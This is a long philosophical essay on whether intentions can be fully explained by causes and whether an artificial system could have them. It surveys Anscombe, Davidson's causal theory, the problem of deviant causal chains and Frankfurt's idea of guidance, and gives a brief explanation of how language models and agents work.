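# Can intentions be fully explained by causes, and can an artificial system have them?

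## What an intention is, and what a causal explanation of it would have to explain

To intend something is to be set on doing it or bringing it about. People routinely ascribe intentions to one another, and many now ascribe them to AI systems. Philosophers disagree about what these ascriptions describe. Some hold that an intention is a state of the agent with the right causes and effects, so a complete causal account would fully explain it. Others think that even a complete causal account would miss what makes behaviour intentional. Which view is right bears on whether an artificial system could intend anything, and on what would count as evidence that it did.

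Much of the modern debate goes back to a question in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). If we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it, what is left over? On the usual reading, something must be left over, because an arm can go up without anyone raising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm rises because somebody tickles her. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all looked for the difference in what came before the movement, a desire or an act of will. Many of their successors proposed an intention instead.

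The subtraction may be a mistake, though, because it assumes that raising an arm consists of the arm rising plus some further ingredient. In the lecture notes *Anscombe I*, Holton compares this with colour. Everything red is coloured, but being red is not being coloured plus a second, independent factor. Holton thinks Wittgenstein probably meant to reject the subtraction rather than solve it.

It also matters what we contrast the raised arm with. A person who sneezes or blushes has done something in a weak sense. A spider walking across a table does more, because it controls its legs and moves them to get somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) takes this example from Harry Frankfurt and treats the spider's walk as purposeful activity below the level of intentional action. So a theory that distinguishes the raised arm from the tickled one may still not distinguish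 the voter's action from the spider's walk.

### Three uses of one word

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the subject through three ways people speak of it. They speak of intending to do something later, as when someone intends to review a book that she has not yet opened. They speak of the intention with which a person acts, as when a woman goes upstairs with the intention of fetching her camera. And they speak of acting intentionally, as when a man slams a door on purpose.

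Anscombe thought that the three uses of the word are connected, and are not separate meanings like the two meanings of "bank". If the woman on the stairs is asked why she is going up, she can reply that she is going to fetch her camera, that she is fetching her camera, or that she is doing it in order to fetch her camera. Holton notes in *Anscombe II* that Anscombe regarded these answers as interchangeable, though only up to a point. The reviewer who has not started has an intention but has not yet acted on it. Someone who doodles for no particular reason acts intentionally but with no further intention. A good theory has to explain both why the three uses belong together and how one can apply without another. Even Donald Davidson, the best-known defender of a causal theory, came to see that the first version of his theory could not account for the reviewer's intention.

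A causal theory must also explain how an action can be intentional under some descriptions but not others. In an example of Anscombe's, a man sawing a plank is also sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. If he doesn't know that the plank belongs to Smith, he intentionally saws a plank but does not intentionally saw Smith's. Whether he acted intentionally therefore depends on the description. The movement of the saw has the same causes under every description, so the theory needs a cause that somehow includes the description, such as a desire to saw a plank.

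### Desire, prediction and aboutness

A person can want something without intending to do what it takes to get it. She can want clean teeth, know that she needs a dentist to clean them, and still go years without making an appointment. She lacks any commitment to going, and Michael Bratman built his account of intentions as plans on this difference between wanting and intending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), however, philosophers mostly agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, in the minimal sense in which even a reluctant promise-keeper wants to keep her promise.

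Prediction is harder to separate from intention, because the same words can express either. Suppose a student says, "I am going to fail this exam." Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, suggests asking her to justify this. If she replies that she has failed every other exam in the course, she is offering evidence, and her remark was a prediction. If she replies that she wants to annoy her parents, she is saying what attracts her about failing, and her remark expressed an intention.

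Intention and belief need not exclude each other. It sounds odd to say "I intend to finish tonight, but I might not", and many philosophers conclude that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. But believing that one will do something is not enough for intending it. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping for his wages. He foresees that the people inside will die. If he honestly says he cares only about the job, he does not intend their deaths. Whether he poisons them *intentionally* is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention counts the poisoning as intentional but unintended, while Anscombe, whose case this is, held that "I was only doing my job" is not the kind of answer that marks an intentional action.

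A third distinction, between intention and intentionality, causes more trouble in discussions of AI because the words are so alike. *Intentionality* is the philosopher's term for aboutness. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a fear of a dog is about the dog. Sentences and pictures have intentionality too. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere*, with the image of a mind aimed at its object like a drawn bow, and warns against confusing it with "intention" in the everyday sense. Intentions have intentionality, since an intention to go home is about going home, but so do beliefs, hopes and regrets, which are not intentions.

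Confusing aboutness with intention can lead researchers to misread their evidence. Suppose they find that a language model has an internal state that carries the information that the subject of a sentence is plural, and that the model uses this state to choose the verb. This is some evidence of aboutness, but not yet evidence that the model intends to do anything.

### Reasons and causes

"Why?" can ask for evidence, a cause, or a person's reason, and Speaks gives an example of each. "Because the sign said so" gives evidence that the cafeteria is serving french fries. "Because a fuse blew" gives the cause of the lights going out. "Because he needed more coffee" gives a man's reason for suddenly leaving a lecture, which is what, in his eyes, counted in favor of leaving, and a fuse has no reasons of this kind. Anscombe used this last sense of "Why?" to distinguish intentional actions as a class.

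A mental cause of an action need not be a reason for it, so the distinction between reasons and causes is not the same as the distinction between the mental and the physical. Anscombe's example is "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled." The speaker cites something mental and knows about it without having to investigate, but being startled was not a reason for knocking over the cup, and the speaker had no other reason. Anscombe left some cases undecided, such as "I put it down because he told me to," which could give either a reason or a cause.

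Nothing so far shows that a reason cannot also be a cause. Perhaps the man's need for coffee both gave him a reason to leave and caused his legs to move. According to the 2002 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most philosophers of action think explanations by reasons are causal in some way.

The word "cause" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* lists four kinds of answer that Aristotle allowed to a why-question, and two of them matter here. The *efficient cause* of a statue is the source of the change that produced it, such as the sculptor. Its *formal cause* is what makes it the thing it is, such as its shape. In modern English, "cause" almost always means an efficient cause. Anscombe meant a formal cause when she wrote that practical knowledge, an agent's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, is the cause of what it understands.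 The knowledge helps make the agent's movements the action they are, rather than being an earlier event that produces them.

### Three claims that the title question contains

The question of whether causes can fully explain intentions combines at least three questions, and a person can give them different answers. In all three, "cause" means efficient cause.

The *causal origin claim* holds that every intention arises from earlier causes. The *causal explanation claim* holds that when we ordinarily explain an action by the agent's intention or reason, we are citing one of the action's causes. The *causal reduction claim*, the most ambitious of the three, holds that causal facts alone make something an intention or an intentional action, so anyone who knew all the causal facts and could put them together would know everything that makes it one.

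Suppose Ruth raises her hand at a meeting to vote for a motion. A neuroscientist with perfect instruments traces the movement back through her muscles and brain to the coffee she drank, a conversation last week, and her upbringing. Ruth can accept all of this, and agree that her intention to vote had causes which themselves had causes, but still deny that any of it makes her raised hand a vote rather than a stretch. She might say it is a vote because of its place in what she is doing, the place she gives it when, asked what she is doing, she answers "I'm voting for the motion."

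The example of a sonnet suggests that this position is consistent. Every copy of a sonnet has a causal history of ink and paper, but it is a sonnet because of its form. A defender of the reduction claim will reply with the example of a footprint. A hollow in wet sand is a footprint only if a foot pressed it there, and an exact duplicate that the tide scooped out is not one, so the causal history settles what kind of thing the hollow is. The two sides disagree about whether intentional actions are more like sonnets or more like footprints. Proof that intentions have causes cannot settle this, since sonnets and footprints both have causes.

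The other claims can also be held separately. Davidson defended the causal explanation claim but doubted that anyone could carry out the reduction. Someone who believes that a few brain events have no prior cause must give up the origin claim, but can keep the other two as long as intentions, once present, have the right effects. This debate is therefore distinct from the one about determinism.

The reduction claim is the hardest to establish. Its defender has to say in purely causal terms what separates the cup knocked over in fright from the cup knocked over on purpose, and the deaths that the man at the pump foresees from the wages he is after. She must also account for the intention of the reviewer who has done nothing yet. People sometimes mistake a smaller task for this one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention points out, one can take it as given that Ruth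 raised her hand and ask only what more it takes for her to have raised it intentionally. An answer would be worth having, but it would assume the notion of someone's *doing* something, which a full reduction also has to explain in causal terms.

### How a language model works, and how it becomes an agent

The origin claim is hardly disputed for AI systems. People built them, and each internal state is computed by arithmetic from earlier states and inputs, sometimes with a random draw. The open questions are about explanation and reduction, and answering them requires a rough understanding of how these systems work.

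A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number attached to it, its *weight*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training adjusts these weights little by little; in ordinary use they then stay as they are. *Activations* are the values that the units take while a particular text passes through the network, and so they change with every input. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

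P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A program picks a token on the basis of these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

Developers first train the network on text and code, often trillions of words of it. An algorithm compares the probabilities the network gave for the next token with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting system continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. They also teach the most advanced models to write out reasoning before they answer.

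Much of this later training is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, and some procedure scores the attempt. The score, or reward, might record whether code passed its tests, or how highly a second model, itself trained on human rankings, rates an answer. The algorithm then changes the weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more probable. The reward is a number in the rule for updating the weights. Its name is misleading, because the model need not want the reward or even have any information about it. Whether such training produces anything like a goal depends on what the resulting network is like.

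Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a model's first training, which rewarded predicting tokens, that predicting tokens is all the model does. Anyone who reasons this way overlooks the model's later training and mistakes what training rewarded for a full description of what the system does.

A language model agent is a model of this kind plus a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes a request to use one of them, and the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. The weights usually stay fixed, so only the text so far carries over from one step to the next, along with any notes that the model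 has saved and the program later feeds back in. A plan that the model writes at the first step can therefore affect what it does at the fortieth.

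## The causal theory of action and the problem of deviant causes

When a language model agent follows a plan that it wrote forty steps earlier, the plan is one of the causes of what it does. The network's weights and the wording of the task are also causes, but nobody calls them intentions. The causal theory of action is the best-developed attempt to say what sort of cause an intention or a reason would have to be. It holds that behaviour is intentional because the agent's mental states cause it in the right way, and most of the trouble has come from saying what "in the right way" means.

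### Why Larry went to the barber

In the early 1960s many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, they thought that even the explanation "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did most to end that consensus, with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints it alongside later papers in which he retracts some of its claims.

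The paper begins with what a reason is. To explain an action by the agent's reason, we have to see something that the agent saw in it, some feature that she liked or wanted or took to be her duty. Davidson calls any such favourable attitude a *pro attitude*. The term covers moral principles and lifelong tastes as well as passing whims, and it does not imply approval. A man may have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint without once believing that it would be worth doing. The agent must also believe that her action has the feature in question. The attitude and the belief together make up a *primary reason*:

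A primary reason why an agent performed an action, under a given description, consists of the agent's pro attitude towards actions with some property and the agent's belief that the action, under that description, has that property.

The reference to a description lets the theory handle cases like Smith's plank. Suppose a man flips a switch, and in doing so turns on the light and alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it, but he had no beliefs about a prowler. His primary reason therefore explains the action under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "alerting the prowler".

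A person can have such a reason and do the thing without doing it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both there. Both pairs of attitudes satisfy (a) and (b), so either would make sense of the trip. But suppose he went only for the haircut. Then "He went because he wanted a haircut" is true and "He went because he wanted a cream soda" is false, so the difference must lie in the word "because". On Davidson's view, the wish for a haircut caused Larry to go and the wish for cream soda did not. Anyone who disagrees has to say what else "because" could mean, a demand now known as Davidson's challenge.

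An agent can be wrong about why he acted. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may be mistaken about which of these motives moved him. This supports the causal view, because if a reason were simply whatever made the action look sensible to the agent, it would be hard to see what he was mistaken about.

Davidson argues for the causal account by elimination. He recommends it "failing a satisfactory alternative", and Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, also takes the lack of a real alternative to be Davidson's main argument. The argument therefore depends on the weakness of rival accounts, and teleologists, who explain an action by its goal, have since offered a new rival. The rival Davidson had in view came from A. I. Melden, who thought that a reason explains an action by placing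 it in a wider pattern. For example, when we learn that a driver who raises his arm is nearing a turn, knows he ought to signal, and knows how, we see the raised arm as a signal. Davidson grants that this helps us understand the action. But the same facts could be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend, so they do not show that the driver's reason to signal was his reason for raising his arm.

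### The argument from logical connection

Melden also argued that reasons *cannot* be causes. He relied on David Hume's view that a cause and its effect are logically independent, so only experience can tell us that one follows the other. A desire to signal and an act of signalling do not seem independent in this way, because raising an arm counts as intentional signalling only if the driver wanted or intended to signal. Melden concluded that the connection is logical and therefore not causal.

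The reply is that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal connections hold between events, however we describe them. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but nobody concludes from this that the sun does not cause sunburn. Davidson gives an extreme example. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B", and "The cause of B caused B" is then true as a matter of logic, even though A still caused B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Annette Baier had found similar problems in Melden's argument in 1962.

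Whether we explain an event by citing its cause depends on how we describe that cause. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Jack's walking in the room and his stomping in the room may be the same event, which woke Jill, but only the mention of stomping explains why she woke. Similarly, when we give someone's reason, we describe a cause in a way that lets us see the point of the action it caused, so a reason can both make sense of an action and cause it.

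A subtler version of the argument treats a want as only a tendency to act. If wanting to turn on the light just meant being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on, then explaining an action by a want would be like saying that sugar dissolved because it is soluble. Davidson replies that a single test defines solubility, whereas wants are also expressed in feelings and in actions for which they give no reason.

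These replies are convincing, but they show only that reasons *could* be causes. The argument that reasons are causes still rests on cases like Larry's.

### Intending without acting

In 1963 Davidson hoped to avoid treating intentions as separate states. On his view at the time, a man nails boards together with the intention of building a squirrel house if he wants to build one, believes that nailing the boards will help, and nails them for that reason. The phrase "the intention" need not refer to anything further in him. But someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never act on that intention. The theory then has no action to describe, and wanting and believing are not enough for intending, since people want many things they don't intend to pursue.

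Davidson later called this *pure intending* and came to think he could not set it aside as a special case. While someone is writing the "a" of "action", she intends to write the remaining letters, and her attitude towards them seems no different from the one she had just before she started. So intentions of the same kind seem to be present in any action that takes much time. Davidson went on to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable.

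Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) rejected this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who can take one vacation a year and is choosing between Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach. She may be convinced the two are equally desirable and still decide on Daytona Beach. Her judgement of the two places has not changed, but she now intends to go to one of them.

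On Bratman's *planning theory*, her decision changes how she will think and act from then on. She treats the question as settled and stops weighing the two places. She does not reopen it every time she sees a brochure, although she might if she heard a hurricane warning. She begins to reason about means, such as how long to stay and which hotel to book. Her intentions must also fit together. She can *want* both vacations without being irrational, but she cannot sensibly intend to take both if she believes that she can take only one. People need states that work like this because they have limited time to think, and because they cannot book a hotel or arrange to meet a friend based on a decision that may not last until the evening.

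Some evidence from psychology also supports treating intention as a state distinct from desire and belief. In *The Will*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, Carruthers says that cognitive science uses a notion of intention that does not reduce to anything simpler, and that researchers often study it under the name of prospective memory. He also describes some of the mechanisms that make intentions stable. An active intention directs attention and memory towards whatever is relevant to the goal, and attention suppresses its competitors. An activated motor plan suppresses rival movements. And when a person notices that a tempting alternative would frustrate an existing goal, the thought feels slightly bad, which discourages her from pursuing the alternative. Sergio Tenenbaum, however, argues that a special state of future-directed intention is superfluous, because the rational requirements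 on any action in progress already cover plans. But few causal theorists now try to explain action with desires and beliefs alone.

### The missing agent

David Velleman called the version of the causal theory that includes intentions the *standard story*. An agent's desire for an end and her belief about a means jointly cause an intention, which causes her body to move. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), Velleman objected that nobody in this story *does* anything. Mental states cause other mental states and then a movement, and the agent seems to be only the place where this happens.

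Melden worried that if actions had causes, the agent would be a "helpless victim" of what goes on inside him. Davidson replied that a cause need not have an agent behind it, and that the states which cause our free actions are our own reasons. This answers the fear that something else controls our actions, but it does not yet explain what role the agent plays in them.

Velleman's cases make the complaint more precise. A man meets an old friend to resolve a minor difference, finds himself answering more and more sharply, and parts from him in anger. Later he realises that, before they met, his grievances had produced a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his remarks sharp. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused his behaviour, as the causal theory requires, yet he may feel that the quarrel happened to him. Velleman wanted to repair the theory by finding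 a mental state that could play the agent's part, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, rejects this search. Velleman's problem was that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", and she thinks we should look instead at the agent's place in the world and give up the assumptions that made the agent seem to be missing.

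How far this damages the causal theory depends on what we want the theory to explain. An addict who crosses the city to buy a drug buys it on purpose and can say why, so the standard story is right if it classes the purchase as an intentional action. Velleman's cases show that people can do things on purpose without fully endorsing them, and the standard story doesn't capture that distinction. But this is mainly a gap in an account of self-government, and an account of intention could leave it unfilled.

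Others have responded by making the agent herself a cause. Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, reached this view by considering responsibility. Suppose that one man shoots another. If the man's beliefs and desires caused him to fire, Chisholm argues, he could no more have held back than a badly built dam could have withstood a flood. If nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. The remaining possibility is that the man caused it, in a way that differs from one event causing another. Chisholm borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a man's hand moves a staff, whose motion causes a stone to move. Muscles move the hand, and events in the brain move the muscles. But Chisholm thinks that the man himself, and not another event, caused at least one of those brain events.

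Chisholm admits that, because no change in the man brought this brain event about, it is hard to say how the man's causing it differs from its simply happening. He answers that in the first case the man caused it, although "there was nothing that he did to cause it". He adds that we are no better at saying what it is for one event to cause another. That may be so, but with two events we can at least vary the first and see what happens to the second, while with Chisholm's agent we have nothing to vary. His view also requires brain events that no earlier event causes, and he bases his argument for them on ethics rather than on any study of brains.

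Alvarez and Hyman (1998) defend a more modest version in *Agents and their Actions*. They agree that agents are causes but deny that agents cause their *actions*. If a woman's action were an event that she caused, her causing it would either be another action or not. If it were, she must have caused that too, and so on without end. If it were not, we would need a principle to separate the causings that are actions from those that are not, and they know of none that works. They trace the idea that agents cause their actions partly to an ambiguity. "A movement of her finger" can mean her moving the finger or the finger's moving. She causes the finger's moving, which is the result of her action. Her action is her causing of that result, and in their view it is not an event.

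This avoids the regress, but it makes agents very common. Alvarez and Hyman hold that there are inanimate agents, and they point out that we ordinarily say that oxygen rusts iron. Erasmus Mayr likewise treats human agency as one case of causation by substances, which occurs throughout nature. Since the woman and the oxygen are both agents that cause something, agent causation alone cannot explain why she moves her finger intentionally but the oxygen does not rust the iron intentionally.

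### The climber and the wild pigs

To defend the causal reduction claim, a causal theorist has to give purely causal conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary for an action to be intentional. Davidson showed how hard this is with an example that causal theorists have struggled with ever since.

A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be free of the weight and danger, and he knows he would be if he relaxed his grip. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go and cause him to do so, but he does not let go intentionally.

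Davidson credits a different sort of case to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses badly, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead, and his attempt caused the death, yet we would hesitate to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser call the climber's case *primary deviance* and the shooter's case *secondary deviance*. In primary deviance, the causal chain goes wrong before there is any action. In secondary deviance, the agent acts intentionally (the man means to fire the gun), but the chain goes wrong between the action and its result. Some cases combine the two. *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005), a chapter of Rowland Stout's book *Action*, retells Chisholm's story about a nephew who wants to kill his uncle for an inheritance. Agitated by this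 desire, he drives so badly that he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

The chain can also go wrong without a loss of nerve or interference by animals. Davidson imagines that Oedipus, contrary to the legend, is hurrying along the road to kill his father. An old man blocks his way, and Oedipus kills him so he can get on with his main task. The old man is his father. Oedipus killed the old man on purpose, and because he wanted to kill his father, but he did not intentionally kill his father.

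These cases show that an action is not intentional merely because the agent's attitudes cause a result that matches them. They don't show that reasons are not causes, since the attitudes do cause what happens in each case.

### Keeping to the plan

The most promising remedy for secondary deviance is to require that events follow the agent's plan. David Armstrong suggested that the causal chain must correspond, at least roughly, to the agent's practical reasoning. The shooter reasoned that if he pulled the trigger, the gun would fire and the bullet would enter the victim's body, but his reasoning did not include the pigs. In Mele and Moser's more careful version, the actual process must not diverge significantly from the one the agent's evidence indicated. Both versions handle the Oedipus case correctly, because his plan did not include meeting his father at that spot.

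Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that we can always construct another deviant case around a more detailed plan. Suppose the shooter plans to hit his victim in the chest, and does. A bulletproof vest stops the bullet, but the impact knocks her onto a sharp knife, which kills her. To exclude this case, the plan must specify that the bullet itself kills her. Further cases will require further details, until the plan contains more than any real person has in mind. This objection does not seem fatal, because Mele and Moser require only that there be no *significant* divergence from the plan. "Significant" is vague, but so is our ordinary sense of when a lucky result counts as something a person did on purpose.

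Di Nucci's other objection is harder to answer. Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it in mid-flight and steers it to the target. Di Nucci says that Ian did not kill Jen intentionally, or even kill her at all. If that is right, a match between plan and outcome is not enough for intentional action, and the agent must also have controlled the outcome.

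Appealing to the agent's plan does little to resolve the climber case. As John Bishop pointed out, some actions are too basic for us to plan how to do them. A climber who lets go on purpose just opens his hands. He has no view about how his decision leads his fingers to move, so he has no plan from which the actual causal process could depart.

### Remedies for the climber

In Davidson's version, the climber never chose to let go, so a theory that requires an intention can rule out this case because he lacked one. Suppose instead that he decides to let go in a minute's time, and the decision so horrifies him that his hands open at once. He now has the intention, and it causes what he intended, but he still does not let go on purpose. Davidson saw that adding another mental state would not solve the problem, since we would still have to ask how that state caused the movement.

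Mele proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the behaviour, with nothing in between. The climber's nervousness comes between his intention and the opening of his hands, so this condition excludes his case. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and the movement of a hand. A defender can answer that these are parts of the action, which begins in the brain. She must then explain why the climber's trembling is not part of the action too. If she says that trembling is not something he does, she is relying on the notion of doing something, which the theory was meant to explain.

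Markus Schlosser looked instead at the content of the intention. When someone lets go on purpose, that content explains why her hands open rather than clench. But the climber's hands open because he is nervous, and Schlosser says that nervousness does not cause movements in virtue of any content. Torbjörn Tännsjö replied that ordinary actions also include movements that the content of the intention does not specify. A woman who wants to kick a ball does not have in mind each small movement of her legs. Di Nucci points out that a causal theorist can accept this and say that the kick is intentional but the small movements are not. The small movements are still part of the causal path to the kick, however, so Schlosser needs to explain why they preserve the intention's influence and nervousness does not.

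Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith have made more successful proposals, based on how the behaviour would have varied in other circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a man letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently. If he had noticed that a safety latch still attached the rope to his hips, he would have done something else. The nervous climber's hands would have moved the same way regardless. This condition excludes him for what seems to be the right reason, since it specifies what his hands failed to respond to. It can also allow for actions too quick to correct, such as a snap of the fingers, because the person would have moved differently if she had known something different beforehand.

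This remedy is weak because someone else might supply the sensitivity. If Di Nucci's superhero detected the climber's intention and moved his hands for him, adjusting for sticky ropes and safety latches, the movements would vary exactly as they should, but the climber would still not be the one making them. So it also matters who or what supplies the sensitivity.

Harry Frankfurt argued against the causal theory in 1978, claiming that a movement is an action because the person is *guiding* it while it happens, not because of what came before it. A person can guide a movement without intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he guides the car as long as he is ready and able to intervene. The climber isn't guiding his hands as they open, because he cannot stop them. Kieran Setiya restates the idea as part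 of a causal theory, in which a desire causes a person's intentional behaviour and continues to guide it towards the desire's object.

Frankfurt's account gives a clear verdict on the climber, but it too depends on an unexplained notion, that of guidance by the agent. Frankfurt distinguishes purposive movements that the agent guides from those that only a mechanism inside her guides, such as her pupils adjusting to the light. A causal theorist who adopts his account must explain what makes guidance the agent's own, which is close to the problem Velleman raised about the standard story.

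Di Nucci takes Frankfurt's insight as a reason to abandon the causal theory. He argues that control is necessary for action, and that a theory which defines actions by their causal history leaves control out. This argument works against a theory that mentions only what happened before the movement. It is less effective against the causal reduction claim, because a cause that operates throughout an action is still a cause, and Di Nucci allows that causal mechanisms may constitute guidance. He has shown that the reduction, if it is possible, must refer to the continuing control of behaviour as well as to its origins.

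More recent proposals draw on the science of how people control their movements. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie distinguish intentions to act later and intentions to act now from *motor* intentions, which specify movements in fine detail. They locate the climber's failure at the motor level. Wayne Wu attributes such failures to a lack of attention, and Joshua Shepherd to a breakdown in the causal pathways that make flexible behaviour possible. These accounts have the advantage of describing how control works in actual people. But a causal theorist who adopts one of them must either say that the human motor system defines the right way for an intention to cause behaviour, which implies that nothing without such a system could act intentionally, or allow that other systems might do the same job and explain what that job is. The most plausible explanations again appeal to sensitivity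 and guidance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution to the problem of deviant causes. What Speaks calls the modest response accepts this and draws a comparison with the causal theory of perception. To see a tree, a person must have an experience that the tree causes in the right way, and philosophers can reasonably leave it to scientists to discover what that way is. Speaks also asks whether this response leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'.

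### What Davidson gave up and what he kept

Davidson did not expect anyone to solve the problem of deviant causes. In 1963 he had looked forward to a full statement of the conditions for intentional action, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of "spelling out" how attitudes must cause actions.

Davidson had reasons for doubt beyond the shortage of good proposals. He thought that a desire and a belief explain an action in the right way only if they cause it through something like a process of reasoning. But a man may want something, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and have no stronger desire against it, yet never put the two thoughts together. The theory therefore has to explain what putting them together properly involves, and how someone decides when her evidence and her desires conflict. Davidson thought that this could not be done without notions such as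 evidence and good reasons for believing, which go beyond the theory's original notions of belief, desire and cause. He also argued that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

This is a reason to doubt the causal reduction claim, but it does not disprove it. Someone might still explain good reasoning in causal terms, perhaps by what a reasoning system evolved or learned to do. But defenders of the claim cannot treat that explanation as a detail to fill in later, because the difference between the climber and a man who lets go on purpose depends on it.

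The claim that reasons explain actions by causing them does not depend on the reduction. A person who sees a rock hit a window can be certain that the rock broke it without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. Similarly, we can know that Larry's wish for a haircut caused him to go to the barber without being able to say, in general, how a wish must cause an action to be the agent's reason for it. Davidson also thought that his early account, though it could not define acting with an intention, still mattered to metaphysics because it showed that such action requires no mysterious acts of will beyond the agent's attitudes and the events they cause. He called this reduction "not definitional but ontological". He later had to count intentions among those attitudes to account for pure intending.

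Davidson had to concede to his opponents that the "because" in explanations by reasons means more than "caused by". The climber's hands loosened because he wanted to be rid of the weight, but this is true only as a statement about causes, since he did not let go for a reason. Davidson challenged the non-causal theorists to say what "because" means when it gives a reason, and his own theory provides only part of the answer.

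Even so, the causal theory sets a substantial condition for acting on an intention, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a machine. The agent must have a state that represents what it is to do. To work as an intention, this state must settle what the agent will do, persist, prompt a search for means, and rule out conflicting plans. It must also produce the behaviour and keep guiding it, so that the behaviour would change if the circumstances, or the agent's information about them, changed in relevant ways. It is not enough that an intention would make sense of the behaviour, as a wish for cream soda would make sense of Larry's trip. Nor is it enough that the agent sincerely cites the intention, since Charles's poisoner could sincerely cite the wrong motive. The condition does not depend on what the agent is made of. The most direct test would be to find the state, alter it, and see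 whether the behaviour changes to match.

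## Accounts that explain intention without causes

Looking for an intention by finding and altering an inner state assumes that intentions are inner states, which Elizabeth Anscombe thought leads philosophers astray. In *Intention*, she argued that an intention lies in how the action is organised, not in something that starts the body moving, and that the agent knows about this organisation in a way that nobody else does. On her view, calling an action intentional does not mention any extra feature of it. Teleologists reject the causal theory on different grounds. They hold that we explain an action by stating its goal, and that a goal is not a kind of cause.

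### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She saw that this is close to circular, because anyone unsure which sense she means will be just as unsure what a "reason for acting" is. So she explained the sense by going through the answers people give to the question.

Some answers reject the question "Why?". If a man says "I was not aware I was doing that", or that he knew only because he saw himself doing it, he was not doing it intentionally. If he says he is doodling "for no particular reason", he does not reject the question, just as answering "None" does not reject the question of how much money you have in your pocket. But Anscombe adds that if nobody could ever give any other answer, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

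Other answers give a reason. The agent may say what she hopes to achieve, or she may put the action in a certain light, as "out of friendship" does. A reason may also lie in the past, where it is easy to confuse with a cause. In a passage that God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints, a man explains a killing by saying, "He killed my father." The person who knocked over a cup because a face at the window startled her also mentions an earlier event, but only the man gives a reason. Anscombe explains the difference by saying that his answer involves ideas of good and harm. He has to think of his father's death as a harm, and of the killing as a harm in return, whereas the face at the window would have made the other person jump whatever she thought of it.

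Anscombe used the man at the pump to show what a series of such answers reveals. In her full version, the people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and whoever poisoned the water has told the man that the chiefs' deaths would bring better people to power. Many things are true of him as he works. His muscles are contracting, his arm is casting a face-like shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm. If someone asks why he is beating out that rhythm, he may say that he didn't know he was. But he can say that he is moving his arm because he is operating the pump, operating the pump because he is replenishing the water supply, and replenishing it because he is poisoning the inhabitants.

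For Anscombe this is one action under four descriptions, and the descriptions have an order. The man poisons the inhabitants *by* replenishing their water, not the other way round. Each description after the first gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. He can also say that he wants better people in power, but this states only a further intention, because it does not describe anything he is doing yet. The same question "Why?" therefore links acting intentionally with acting with an intention. Anscombe links both to intentions for the future by noting that "I am going to do it" expresses an intention, and not a mere prediction, when this question applies to it.

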